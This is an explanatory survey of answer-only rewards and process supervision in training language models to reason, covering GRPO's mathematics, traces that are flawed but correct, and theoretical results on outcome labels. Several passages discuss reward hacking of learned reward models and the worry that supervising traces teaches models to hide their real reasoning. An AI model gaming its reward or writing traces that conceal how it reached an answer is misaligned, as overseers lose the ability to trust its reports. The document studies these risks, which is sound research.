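# Answer-Only Rewards and Trajectory Supervision in Training Language Models to Reason

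## Answer-only rewards and the written reasoning they do not score

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises and coding tasks. The model writes some reasoning, called the trace, then gives a final answer and receives a reward if that answer is correct. The trace and final answer together are called a trajectory, or rollout. An answer-only reward does not score the trace, so a careful derivation and a lucky guess receive the same reward if both end in the right answer.

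The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. Its developers replaced the reward model, a learned network that scores responses, with a simple checking function. They gave 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, and trained with an older algorithm called PPO. Later work on reasoning adopted Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and used with scores from a learned reward model. The company DeepSeek then combined GRPO with a rule-based answer check. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, with no human-written reasoning to imitate and no constraint on what the reasoning contained. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

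### One cycle of training

Training repeats a short cycle, which R1-Zero went through 10,400 times. Each cycle starts with a prompt that contains a question and asks the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model generates several responses to the question. Because generation is partly random, the responses differ, and often some reach the right answer while others don't. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question, and *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64.

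Next, a program checks each answer. For a mathematics problem it extracts the final answer, usually from a box, and compares it with the stored solution. For a coding problem it runs the submitted code on test cases. R1-Zero also earned a reward for using the tags properly, but this depended on the tags and not on the text between them. Leaving that format reward aside, response $i$ receives

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its final answer is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

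GRPO turns these rewards into advantages by comparing each response with the rest of its group. For a group of $G$ responses, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

A response that scores above its group's average has a positive advantage, and one that scores below it has a negative advantage. The last step of the cycle changes the model's parameters so that the former become more likely and the latter less likely. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write this update in a simplified form:

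$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid q).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y_i$ to question $q$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction to move the parameters to make that response more likely. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model produces one at a time. The single number $A_i$ therefore multiplies the contribution of every token in the response, so no step of the trace gets its own credit or blame.

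Suppose the task is to simplify 16/64, and four of eight responses give the correct answer, 1/4. The rewards are four ones and four zeros, with a mean of 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong response has an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

Among the four correct responses, one divides the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16 and gets 1/4. Another crosses out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, which also leaves 1/4. The second method is invalid but happens to work for this fraction. Both responses have an advantage of +1, so the update makes both more likely. Among the wrong responses, one may have found the common factor of 16 and then made a mistake in the final division. It receives −1, the same as a response that made no attempt.

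The advantages depend on how many responses in the group are correct. If only one of eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the responses vary little in correctness. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures also depend on how the standard deviation is computed. Averaging over $G - 1$ instead of $G$ would turn ±1 into about ±0.94. With either method, two correct responses in the same group get the same advantage. If all eight are correct, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning, even if half of the traces are nonsense.

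Training over many groups is more likely to favor sound reasoning than a single group suggests. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) derives the average GRPO update, which weights each step in proportion to how much it changes the model's chance of finishing with the correct answer. Crossing out digits gives the wrong answer for nearly all other fractions, so a training set with plenty of fractions would make the habit rarer. But the average update reinforces a flawed step that regularly leads to right answers. Much of the disagreement about answer-only rewards is about how common such steps are.

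### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026), a study of ranking correct responses against one another, includes an example from a model that reasons about images. The model's written reasoning concludes that X = −11, but its boxed answer is 10. Because 10 is correct, the response earns the full reward even though the reasoning contradicts the answer. If the model had boxed −11, as its reasoning implied, it would have earned nothing.

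*ContextRL* (2026) contains an example whose error is harder to spot than the contradiction in that trace. The model picks the correct option in a multiple-choice physics question about the forces between magnets. However, the model's trace describes the first pair of magnets as attracting, with a north pole facing a south pole, when the picture shows two south poles that repel each other. The answer follows from this false premise, so a reader would have to look at the picture to catch the mistake.

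Multiple-choice questions make such accidents more likely. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) attributes this to the small number of possible outputs. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and wrong options that are easy to rule out improve the odds further. Guessing is much less likely to succeed on a question with an open numerical answer. Two studies of the same reward could therefore reach different conclusions partly because their training questions have different formats.

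### Four properties of a trace

Researchers can mean quite different things when they call a trace bad or "unfaithful". Jia and colleagues, for example, call the X = −11 trace unfaithful, but they then measure whether traces agree with answers. It helps to distinguish four properties.

A trace is valid if its steps are correct and complete enough to establish the answer. Wen and colleagues use nearly the same standard, "logically accurate and complete". A trace is consistent if its conclusion matches the answer the model gives, sufficient if a reader could recover the answer from it, and causally important if the model's answer depends on it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) study sufficiency and causal importance in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* and give a formal metric for each.

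The invented traces below all give 1/4 as their final answer to the question about 16/64, so an answer-only reward gives them all the same reward.

| Property that fails | Trace | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Cancel the 6 in 16 against the 6 in 64. That leaves 1/4. | The rule is false, although the result is right. |
| Consistency | Divide both numbers by 16. The top becomes 1 and the bottom becomes 8, so the fraction is 1/8. | The trace concludes 1/8, and the model answers 1/4. |
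| Sufficiency | The greatest common factor is 16, so dividing both numbers by it gives the simplest form. | This is correct, but a reader who has only the trace cannot name the answer. |
| Causal importance | 16 ÷ 16 = 1 and 64 ÷ 16 = 4, so the fraction is 1/4. | The model gives 1/4 even when someone deletes the trace. |

If the final answer is right but the trace reaches a different conclusion, the trace must contain an error or a gap, so every inconsistent response with a correct answer is also flawed-but-correct. But a flawed-but-correct response need not be inconsistent, since the digit-cancelling and magnet traces agree with their answers and are still invalid. A count of inconsistent responses therefore understates the number of invalid traces behind correct answers, perhaps by a lot.

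Insufficient traces also occur in practice. On tasks such as manipulating a matrix, Yu and colleagues found that a model could become more accurate while its traces degenerated into general plans or partial restatements of the task, without the intermediate results a reader needs to follow the reasoning.

Unlike the other three, causal importance cannot be judged by reading the trace. The arithmetic in the last row's trace is correct, but only an experiment on the model, such as cutting the trace short and asking for the answer anyway, would reveal that the answer did not depend on it. Yu and colleagues point out that an answer may also depend heavily on a trace that is too vague for an outsider to check. Faithfulness in the strict sense, the degree to which a trace reflects how the model reached its answer, requires causal importance but is not guaranteed by it, since a trace can influence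 the answer and still omit a consideration that influenced the answer more.

Which property matters depends on what the trace is for. A student learning to reduce fractions needs a valid trace, even if the model did not use it. Someone reading traces to find out whether a model is cheating needs them to reflect what actually produced the answer, so a valid derivation that the model did not use does not help.

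### Outcome and process supervision

Outcome supervision is a training signal that depends only on the final result, while process supervision depends on the reasoning. An answer-only reward is the simplest form of outcome supervision. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. One version of the model generated its own solutions and trained on those that ended in the right answer. Another learned to imitate solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because the steps are the target. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer among 96 samples.

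The version trained on answers and the version that imitated people gave wrong final answers at nearly the same rate, 23.5% and 22.3%. Among solutions with correct final answers, human annotators found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the version trained on answers and 11.4% of those from the version that imitated people. The annotators disagreed a good deal, however. If both had to object to a solution, the figures fall to 7.9% and 4.8%, and if one objection was enough, they rise to 31.7% and 18.0%, so the gap between the two methods is suggestive at best. It is clearer that the researchers could infer little about the quality of the steps from the nearly equal accuracy.

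Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, extended the comparison to harder mathematics. Human labellers marked individual steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and the team used the roughly 800,000 labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a trace. The solutions this PRM ranked highest among many candidates were correct for 78.2% of a sample of test problems from the MATH dataset, clearly more than those chosen by a reward model trained on final answers. The researchers did not use the PRM's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result does not show what happens when a model learns from such scores.

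When a process signal enters training, it can apply to single steps or to the whole trace. Step-level supervision gives each step its own reward. In *DeepSeekMath*, a PRM scores the steps, GRPO normalises the scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. In a trace of three steps with normalised scores of +1, −1 and +0.5, tokens in the first step receive an advantage of +0.5, those in the faulty second step −0.5, and those in the third +0.5. The update discourages the faulty step and encourages the other two, whereas an answer-only reward would have encouraged all three or discouraged all three.

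Whole-trace supervision assigns one score to the entire trace, often using a judge, a language model prompted to assess reasoning. In one experiment, Jia and colleagues add a judge's score between 0 and 1 to the answer reward. A correct response can then total 2 if its derivation is clean, but stays at 1 if the derivation is worthless. Because these responses have different advantages, the model can learn even from a group in which every answer is correct.

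A PRM can be used without step-level supervision. Jia and colleagues also test a PRM, but they average its step scores into one number per response and give the model in training only that number. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) makes a related distinction between the type of reward model and the type of data used to train it, since a PRM can be trained without step-by-step labels. Any signal that depends on the trace as well as the answer counts as trajectory supervision, whether it scores each step or the whole response.

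### Two questions and three views

Whether an answer reward can secure sound reasoning is a separate question from whether supervising traces adds anything to it. An answer reward might leave many traces flawed, and trajectory supervision might still fail to repair them, because a PRM or a judge makes mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. This is called reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without the improvement it was meant to track. Guo and colleagues had seen it with learned reward models in large-scale training, so they used none, whether outcome-based or process-based, on reasoning tasks.

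Researchers have taken three positions on whether to reward written reasoning. Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding answers is enough, because valid traces lead to correct answers more often than invalid ones do, so training favours them. Jia and colleagues and Yu and colleagues argue that training should also reward some property of the trace, because a correct answer is an incomplete objective. Others argue that developers should not reward written reasoning at all, because a model that learns to write reasoning its trainers approve of may stop revealing how it reaches its answers. Guo and colleagues came close to this last approach with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but they left its reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

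## The view that answer rewards already favour correct reasoning

People who think answer-only rewards are enough argue that valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning, so training on many responses should make valid reasoning more common. They accept that an individual response with flawed reasoning still earns the full reward if its answer is correct. If they are right, developers can train a model to reason well without paying for step labels or risking the errors of learned judges.

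### Why valid traces gain on average

Wen and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about GRPO. Let $v$ be the probability that a trace is valid, $a$ the probability that a valid trace yields a correct answer, and $b$ the probability that an invalid trace does. They assume that $a > b$, arguing that pre-training on vast amounts of text gives a model strong logical habits. They also assume that the group of responses contains both right and wrong answers and is large enough for its average reward to be stable.

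A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so a valid trace has an expected reward of $a$ and an invalid trace has an expected reward of $b$. The group's mean reward is a weighted average of the two, and its standard deviation follows from the mean, as it does for any quantity that is always 0 or 1:

$$\mu = va + (1-v)b, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

Subtracting the mean from each expected reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the expected advantages:

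$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{valid}] = \frac{(1-v)(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{invalid}] = \frac{-v(a-b)}{\sigma}.$$

If $a$ exceeds $b$, the expected advantage is positive for valid traces and negative for invalid ones. This holds even if valid traces are rare at the start, in which case $1-v$ is close to 1 and each valid trace is strongly reinforced.

Suppose half of a model's traces are valid, 90% of the valid ones lead to a correct answer, and 30% of the invalid ones do. Then $v = 0.5$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, the group mean is 0.6, and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Among 100 responses, the typical counts are:

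| | Right answer (advantage +0.82) | Wrong answer (advantage −1.22) | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 valid traces | 45 | 5 | +0.61 |
| 50 invalid traces | 15 | 35 | −0.61 |

The average advantage for invalid traces is negative because 35 of the 50 end in wrong answers. The other 15 are flawed-but-correct, and each gets an advantage of (1 − 0.6)/0.49, or about +0.82, the same as a valid trace with a correct answer. They make up a quarter of the 60 responses that the update reinforces. The theorem is about the average invalid trace, so it can hold even when GRPO rewards many invalid traces.

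The class average could still be enough over repeated updates. If $v$ rises to 0.9 while $a$ and $b$ stay fixed, the expected advantage of an invalid trace falls to about −1.47, and only about 4% of correct answers come from invalid traces. Wen and colleagues expect faster training than this because they think $a$ will rise and $b$ will fall as the model improves.

The proof's result about expected advantages does not guarantee a matching change in the model's behaviour, because the proof does not model how updating on one response affects others. All of a model's responses depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes one valid trace more likely can also make a similar invalid trace more likely.

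The algebra also does not depend on what "valid" means. Wen and colleagues point out that one can replace valid and invalid traces with long and short ones. If long traces reach the right answer more often, GRPO favours length, which is how they explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew during training. By the same reasoning, GRPO favours any property that tends to accompany correct answers, and it favours validity only to the extent that validity is one of those properties.

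### Counting only right answers with valid traces

The theorem was partly a response to a dispute about Pass@K, the probability that at least one of $K$ sampled responses to a question is correct. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that RLVR raises Pass@1, but that the base model overtakes the trained one when $K$ is large enough. They concluded that the base model could already produce all the correct reasoning, and that training only made it easier to sample.

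Wen and colleagues reply that a large $K$ gives too much credit to luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. They propose CoT-Pass@K, named after "chain of thought", another term for a trace. It counts a response as a success only if both the trace and the answer are correct. If $C$ of $G$ sampled responses have correct answers, and $D$ of those also have valid traces, then

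$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}.$$

Each fraction is the chance that all $K$ responses drawn from the sample fail. In the earlier example about simplifying 16/64, four of eight responses reached the correct answer. If the digit-cancelling trace is the only invalid one among those four, Pass@2 is 79% and CoT-Pass@2 is 64%.

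The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other developers had trained from it using DAPO, an open recipe based on GRPO. Checking so many long traces by hand was impractical, so they used a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the verifier. They ran it several times on each trace and reported results under three rules, which accepted a trace if any, most or all of the assessments were favourable. They also checked the verifier's judgments by hand on some of the hardest problems.

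The Pass@K results matched the pattern that Yue and colleagues had described. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $K$ up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which the base model could not have memorised because the questions came out after its training data ended.

The advantage was much less apparent on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could reason its way to a correct answer within a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers, and the DAPO training questions, which were all mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Their theorem concerns the questions a model trains on, so it doesn't predict how far better reasoning will carry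 over to other subjects.

The AIME results are good evidence that RLVR can produce more solutions that are correct throughout, but weaker evidence about the share of correct answers that rest on valid traces. CoT-Pass@1 is accuracy multiplied by that share. If accuracy rises from 20% to 40% and the share stays at 75%, CoT-Pass@1 doubles from 15% to 30%, even though a correct answer is no more likely to have sound reasoning behind it.

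The verifier, a small reasoning model, may also be biased. It might favour the long, self-checking style that reinforcement learning tends to produce, or mark a base model's terse solution as incomplete. The manual checks make a large bias less likely, but they cover only a few cases.

### What happened to validity during training

Wen and colleagues reran the DAPO recipe on Qwen2.5-32B and examined the model at intervals to separate accuracy from validity. The run took more than two weeks on 32 processors and reached about 44% accuracy on AIME 2024, short of the 50% that DAPO's developers had reported. For each training question, they tracked the fraction of responses with a correct answer and, among those, the fraction with a valid trace. They called a question easy if the base model had solved it at least once in 64 attempts, and hard otherwise.

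The share of correct answers with valid traces rose from the earliest steps onward, on both easy and hard questions. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved noticeably within 20 training steps, each consisting of 16 parameter updates. The theorem predicts such an increase, and this result is the paper's most direct support for the view that answer rewards favour valid reasoning.

But validity improved slowly. After 180 steps, accuracy on most easy questions was close to 100%, but a substantial fraction of the correct responses still had flawed traces. On hard questions, too, accuracy rose faster than the share of correct answers with valid traces. Wen and colleagues, the main defenders of answer-only rewards, call for new methods to improve validity faster.

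GRPO is a likely cause of the slowdown, because the model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all correct. Once a model answers a question correctly 99% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 responses are all correct. Training on that question then nearly stops, whether or not the reasoning in the traces is correct.

These results come from one base model, one training recipe and mathematics questions. Other researchers have found that reasoning got worse under answer-only training in other settings, so the steady rise in this run may not be typical.

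### How much more data answer labels require

In a separate line of theory, Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes is no harder statistically than learning from step-by-step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the horizon $H$, the number of steps. This challenges the usual intuition that a learner loses a great deal of information when it sees only a single label at the end of dozens of decisions.

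Their method starts with a dataset of trajectories, each labelled only with its total reward. The learner splits the data in half and uses one half to fit a function that assigns a reward to every step, so that the step rewards add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals. It then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half, where it can apply any algorithm designed for step-level data. If two trajectories share most of their steps but have different totals, the difference is evidence about the rewards of the steps they do not share.

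The theorem limits how wrong the estimated rewards can be about a policy $\pi$, meaning a rule for choosing the next step:

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}} \, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected total reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate, $n$ is the number of trajectories, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The error grows as $H^{3/2}$ and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so doubling the number of steps $H$ requires about eight times as much data for the same accuracy. This growth is steep but much slower than exponential.

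The coverage coefficient $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ measures how well the data represent what the policy does. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and the steps available in them, of how often the policy takes a step to how often the data contain it. Suppose a policy always makes the right choice at each of ten points, and the data contain that choice half the time. If the choices do not affect which situation comes next, the coefficient is 2. The same ratio for complete trajectories would be $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The theorem's main technical achievement is that it relies on the coefficient for individual steps rather than the ratio for complete trajectories.

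This saving may not apply to language models. If the situation is the entire text written so far, two traces that have diverged never reach the same situation again. The ratio for the last step then equals the ratio for the whole trace, and the coefficient can be very large. Recovering the saving would require treating differently worded texts with the same content as a single situation.

The theorem also has little bearing on traces whose flaws leave the reward unchanged. It defines the outcome label as the sum of the step rewards, so it compares two ways of observing the same objective. Suppose each sound step in simplifying 16/64 is worth one point. A trace with two sound steps would total 2, and the digit-cancelling trace might total 0, so a learner who saw only totals could still find out that cancelling digits is bad. RLVR gives both traces a reward of 1, so no amount of data on this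 question would reveal the difference between them.

The same limit applies to the paper's other main result. The paper proves that one can build an optimal process reward model from each step's effect on the expected final reward, which researchers can estimate by completing a solution many times from before and after the step. This model gives step-level rewards without human labels, but it does not penalise a false step unless that step lowers the chance of a correct answer.

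### Results that separate outcome and process supervision

Later work shows that the near-equivalence depends heavily on the assumption that step rewards add up. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that gathers its own data. It gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under a similar coverage condition. It also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of samples needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward, while the number needed to learn from step rewards grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

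Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data is needed when learning from a fixed dataset with only outcome labels. When rewards add up across steps, the number of trajectories needed grows by a factor of $H$, the number of steps. A 50-step task would therefore need roughly 50 times as many trajectories if the constants are similar. They prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor, which is polynomial in $H$ and so consistent with the earlier theorem.

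But Ren and Xie prove that when a trajectory of $H$ steps succeeds only if every step does, any learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even when the coverage coefficient is at most 2. For 30 steps, their bound requires more than 268 million trajectories to get within one eighth of the best possible success rate. The task is like opening a combination lock. Almost every attempt fails, and a failure gives almost no clue about which dials are wrong, whereas feedback on each dial would reveal the combination quickly.

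A proof is more like the lock than like a sum, since one false step invalidates it. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is correct 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are correct, but all 100 are correct only about 37% of the time.

Emadi also derives how quickly the evidence about an early step fades, assuming that each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of the difference between a good and a bad start, measured by a standard statistical distance. After $H - t$ further steps, at most $\eta^{H-t}$ of the original difference remains in the outcome. With $\eta = 0.9$ and a modest initial difference, a million outcomes are enough to evaluate a step up to about 110 steps before the end. With $\eta = 0.7$, the limit is about 32 steps. Sampling more responses from the same starting point, as GRPO does, helps only a little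 if their outcomes are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, any number of responses provides at most as much information as ten independent ones.

This affects the gap $a - b$ in the theorem about GRPO. In the example with $\eta = 0.9$, if the model is right about half the time, an error 50 steps before the end changes the chance of a correct answer by at most about one percentage point. Such errors barely affect accuracy, so an answer-only reward does little to remove them, even though any trace that contains one is invalid.

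Emadi places this setting outside the conditions of *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* because the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the two results don't contradict each other. Guo (2026) finds a milder separation in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, with a gap in the data required of order $n/\log n$ for a chain of $n$ steps. This gap is also compatible with equivalence up to polynomial factors.

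These exponential bounds all describe worst cases. A language model starting RLVR is in a much better position than someone guessing at random, since it already solves some of its training questions and samples new responses as it improves. The bounds show that outcome labels are not always sufficient. Whether they are sufficient for a particular model depends on what it can already do and which questions it trains on.

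### A task on which answer rewards provably produce reasoning

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study this dependence using a task simple enough to analyse completely. The model receives a starting point and a jumbled list of links that form two separate chains of points. It has to output the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth cannot always do this in one step, so it has to output intermediate points first. The reward depends only on the final point it outputs.

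Following the chain link by link solves the task, but so do much less efficient methods, such as wandering back and forth along the chain until reaching the end. An answer-only reward scores all these methods equally. Yet Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training leads a one-layer transformer to follow the chain directly, with an arbitrarily small probability of error at each step. Training takes time polynomial in the length of the chain, and the learned method works on longer problems than those that provided the learning signal.

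The proof requires the training data to include enough simple examples, in which the starting point is close to the end. Without them, the model's behaviour stays almost the same even after exponentially long training. To see why in a simplified case, suppose that leaving the path once gives the model a 50% chance of answering correctly. With one link to go, raising the chance of a correct step from 60% to 70% raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 85%. With 20 links to go, the same improvement raises it by only about 0.04 percentage points, so better reasoning barely increases the reward.

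The team found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model with 3 billion parameters, on systems of arithmetic equations. On test problems at difficulty level 15, a model trained only on that level got 52.9% right, while one trained on a mix of levels 1 to 15 got 96.2%. A model trained on levels 1 to 10 got 91.6%, although none of its training problems were as hard as the test. Training only on very simple problems failed, as training only on level 15 had.

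They also used a language model to label the reasoning in 100 correct solutions to a version of the task with a single chain of dependent variables. Of these, 98 followed the efficient procedure of tracing the chain back and then calculating forward. This is some of the best evidence that an answer-only reward can produce orderly reasoning that nobody specified.

In both tasks, however, bad reasoning is much less likely than correct reasoning to reach the right answer. In the theoretical model, a trace that follows the chain always ends at the right point, while one that jumps off it does so only about half the time, so $a$ is 1 and $b$ is about 0.5. The proof also assumes that the model starts with a slight preference for moving forward. Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore explain how answer rewards can strengthen a weak tendency to reason correctly when the task has no good shortcuts, but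 they do not show that ordinary mathematics questions lack such shortcuts.

### DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding process reward models

Developers also have practical reasons to prefer answer rewards. *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's technical report of January 2025, lists process reward models (PRMs) among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives three difficulties with them. First, it is hard to define a single step outside well-structured problems. Second, it is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labelling may be unreliable and human labelling does not scale. Third, according to the report, a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it to counter this takes more computing power and complicates the training process.

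DeepSeek did find PRMs useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but judged that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefits were small compared with the added computation. The report gives no figures for this comparison, and DeepSeek cautions that its failures do not prove the approach unworkable. This is best read as an experienced team's judgment of the PRMs available at the time. Because the argument is about computation and reliability, it leaves open whether answer-only training makes traces valid.

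DeepSeek went beyond answer-only rewards when training its finished model, R1. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This slightly reduced the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. It also applied a safety reward to the whole response, including the trace. Both rewards supervise the trajectory, but neither depends on whether the reasoning is valid.

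The DeepSeek-R1 developers' experience with another learned reward supports the worry about hacking. According to a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, they used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Those rewards came from models of what people find helpful or safe, so a PRM for mathematics might be easier or harder to exploit.

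### When the theorems fail

The GRPO theorem's conclusion depends on the sign of $a - b$. If $a$ equals $b$, valid and invalid traces both have an expected advantage of zero, and training tends to favour neither. If $a$ is smaller than $b$, training favours invalid traces. Swapping the values in the earlier example, so that $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.9$, gives valid traces an expected advantage of −0.61 and invalid ones +0.61.

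A valid trace is by definition complete enough to establish the answer, so $a$ should usually be high. The more likely problem is that $b$ is also high, because a model that remembers the answer to a well-known question can write almost anything first and still be right. An error in the stored solutions could even make $a$ lower than $b$, since the checking program would then reject the answers that valid traces reach. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not always hold, because a bias from pre-training might happen to produce correct answers and GRPO would then reinforce it. They suggest that human feedback or guidance from another model's solutions may be necessary in such cases.

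The theorem can also hold on average but fail for a particular kind of error. Suppose again that $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, but that a quarter of the invalid traces use a shortcut that gives the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest are right 10% of the time. Invalid traces are still right 30% of the time on average, and their average advantage is still −0.61. But the shortcut has an expected advantage of +0.61, the same as valid reasoning. The other invalid traces have about −1.02, so they disappear first. As they do, $b$ rises towards 0.9, closing the gap between $a$ and $b$ that was supposed to drive out invalid reasoning. Wen and colleagues expect $b$ to fall instead. Whether it rises or falls depends on whether the training questions expose the shortcut.

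Small base models may start with a gap that is too narrow. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve performance on AIME. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 when it imitated R1's solutions, but only 47.0% when it learned through reinforcement alone. Wen and colleagues attribute the weaker result to less favourable values of $v$, $a$ and $b$. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known and did not measure these values.

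*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses information theory to reach a similar condition. It considers a model that writes out its thoughts before predicting whether a piece of reasoning succeeds, and is rewarded only for the prediction. The paper derives a minimum for how much those thoughts must reveal about which steps are correct. The minimum is high when the outcome is hard to guess from the input, the model predicts it accurately, and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome. It falls towards zero if the outcome is easy to guess from the input or if flawed steps often lead to success. Both problems are more likely with multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess can be correct.

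## The view that answer correctness is an incomplete objective

Researchers who consider answer rewards incomplete can accept that training favours valid traces on average. They object that the reward is the same for every response with the right answer, so among those responses it doesn't favour sound derivations over lucky ones.

### Equal rewards for unequal traces

Many reasoning traces can end in the same answer, and some are invalid. An answer-only reward scores them all equally, so something else must determine which ones the trained model writes.

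*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a formal version of this argument. If correct outputs earn 1 and all others earn 0, any model that always answers correctly has the highest possible expected reward. When a question has at least two correct outputs, infinitely many models do this, because a model can divide its probability between those outputs in any proportion. For example, a model that always simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the sixes earns the same reward as one that always divides both numbers by 16.

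Developers often break such ties by adding a penalty for moving away from the base model. They measure the distance by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Dymetman proves that as the penalty becomes very weak, the best possible model approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed. If $\pi_0$ is the base model and $c$ is its probability of answering question $q$ correctly, the limit is

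$$p_*(y \mid q) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(y \mid q)/c & \text{if the final answer in } y \text{ is correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Dividing by $c$ scales up the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so their relative frequencies do not change. In the earlier example, 50 of the 100 responses had valid traces, and 60 reached the right answer, 45 with valid traces and 15 with invalid ones. Removing the 40 wrong responses leaves a model that is always right but whose traces are invalid a quarter of the time. The overall share of valid traces rises from 50% to 75%, consistent with the theorem about GRPO. Among correct responses, the share stays at 75%, and the reward is now at its maximum.

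This calculation treats one question at a time. Training on many questions could still remove a bad method if the method fails on some of them.

### What decides between correct responses

The base model's habits are the most obvious influence. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model even without an explicit penalty. In one experiment, a small network was shown a handwritten digit and rewarded for naming any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a 4. Reinforcement learning settled on answers close to those the network already favoured, whereas training on fixed labels could move it much further. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the examples, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already produces.

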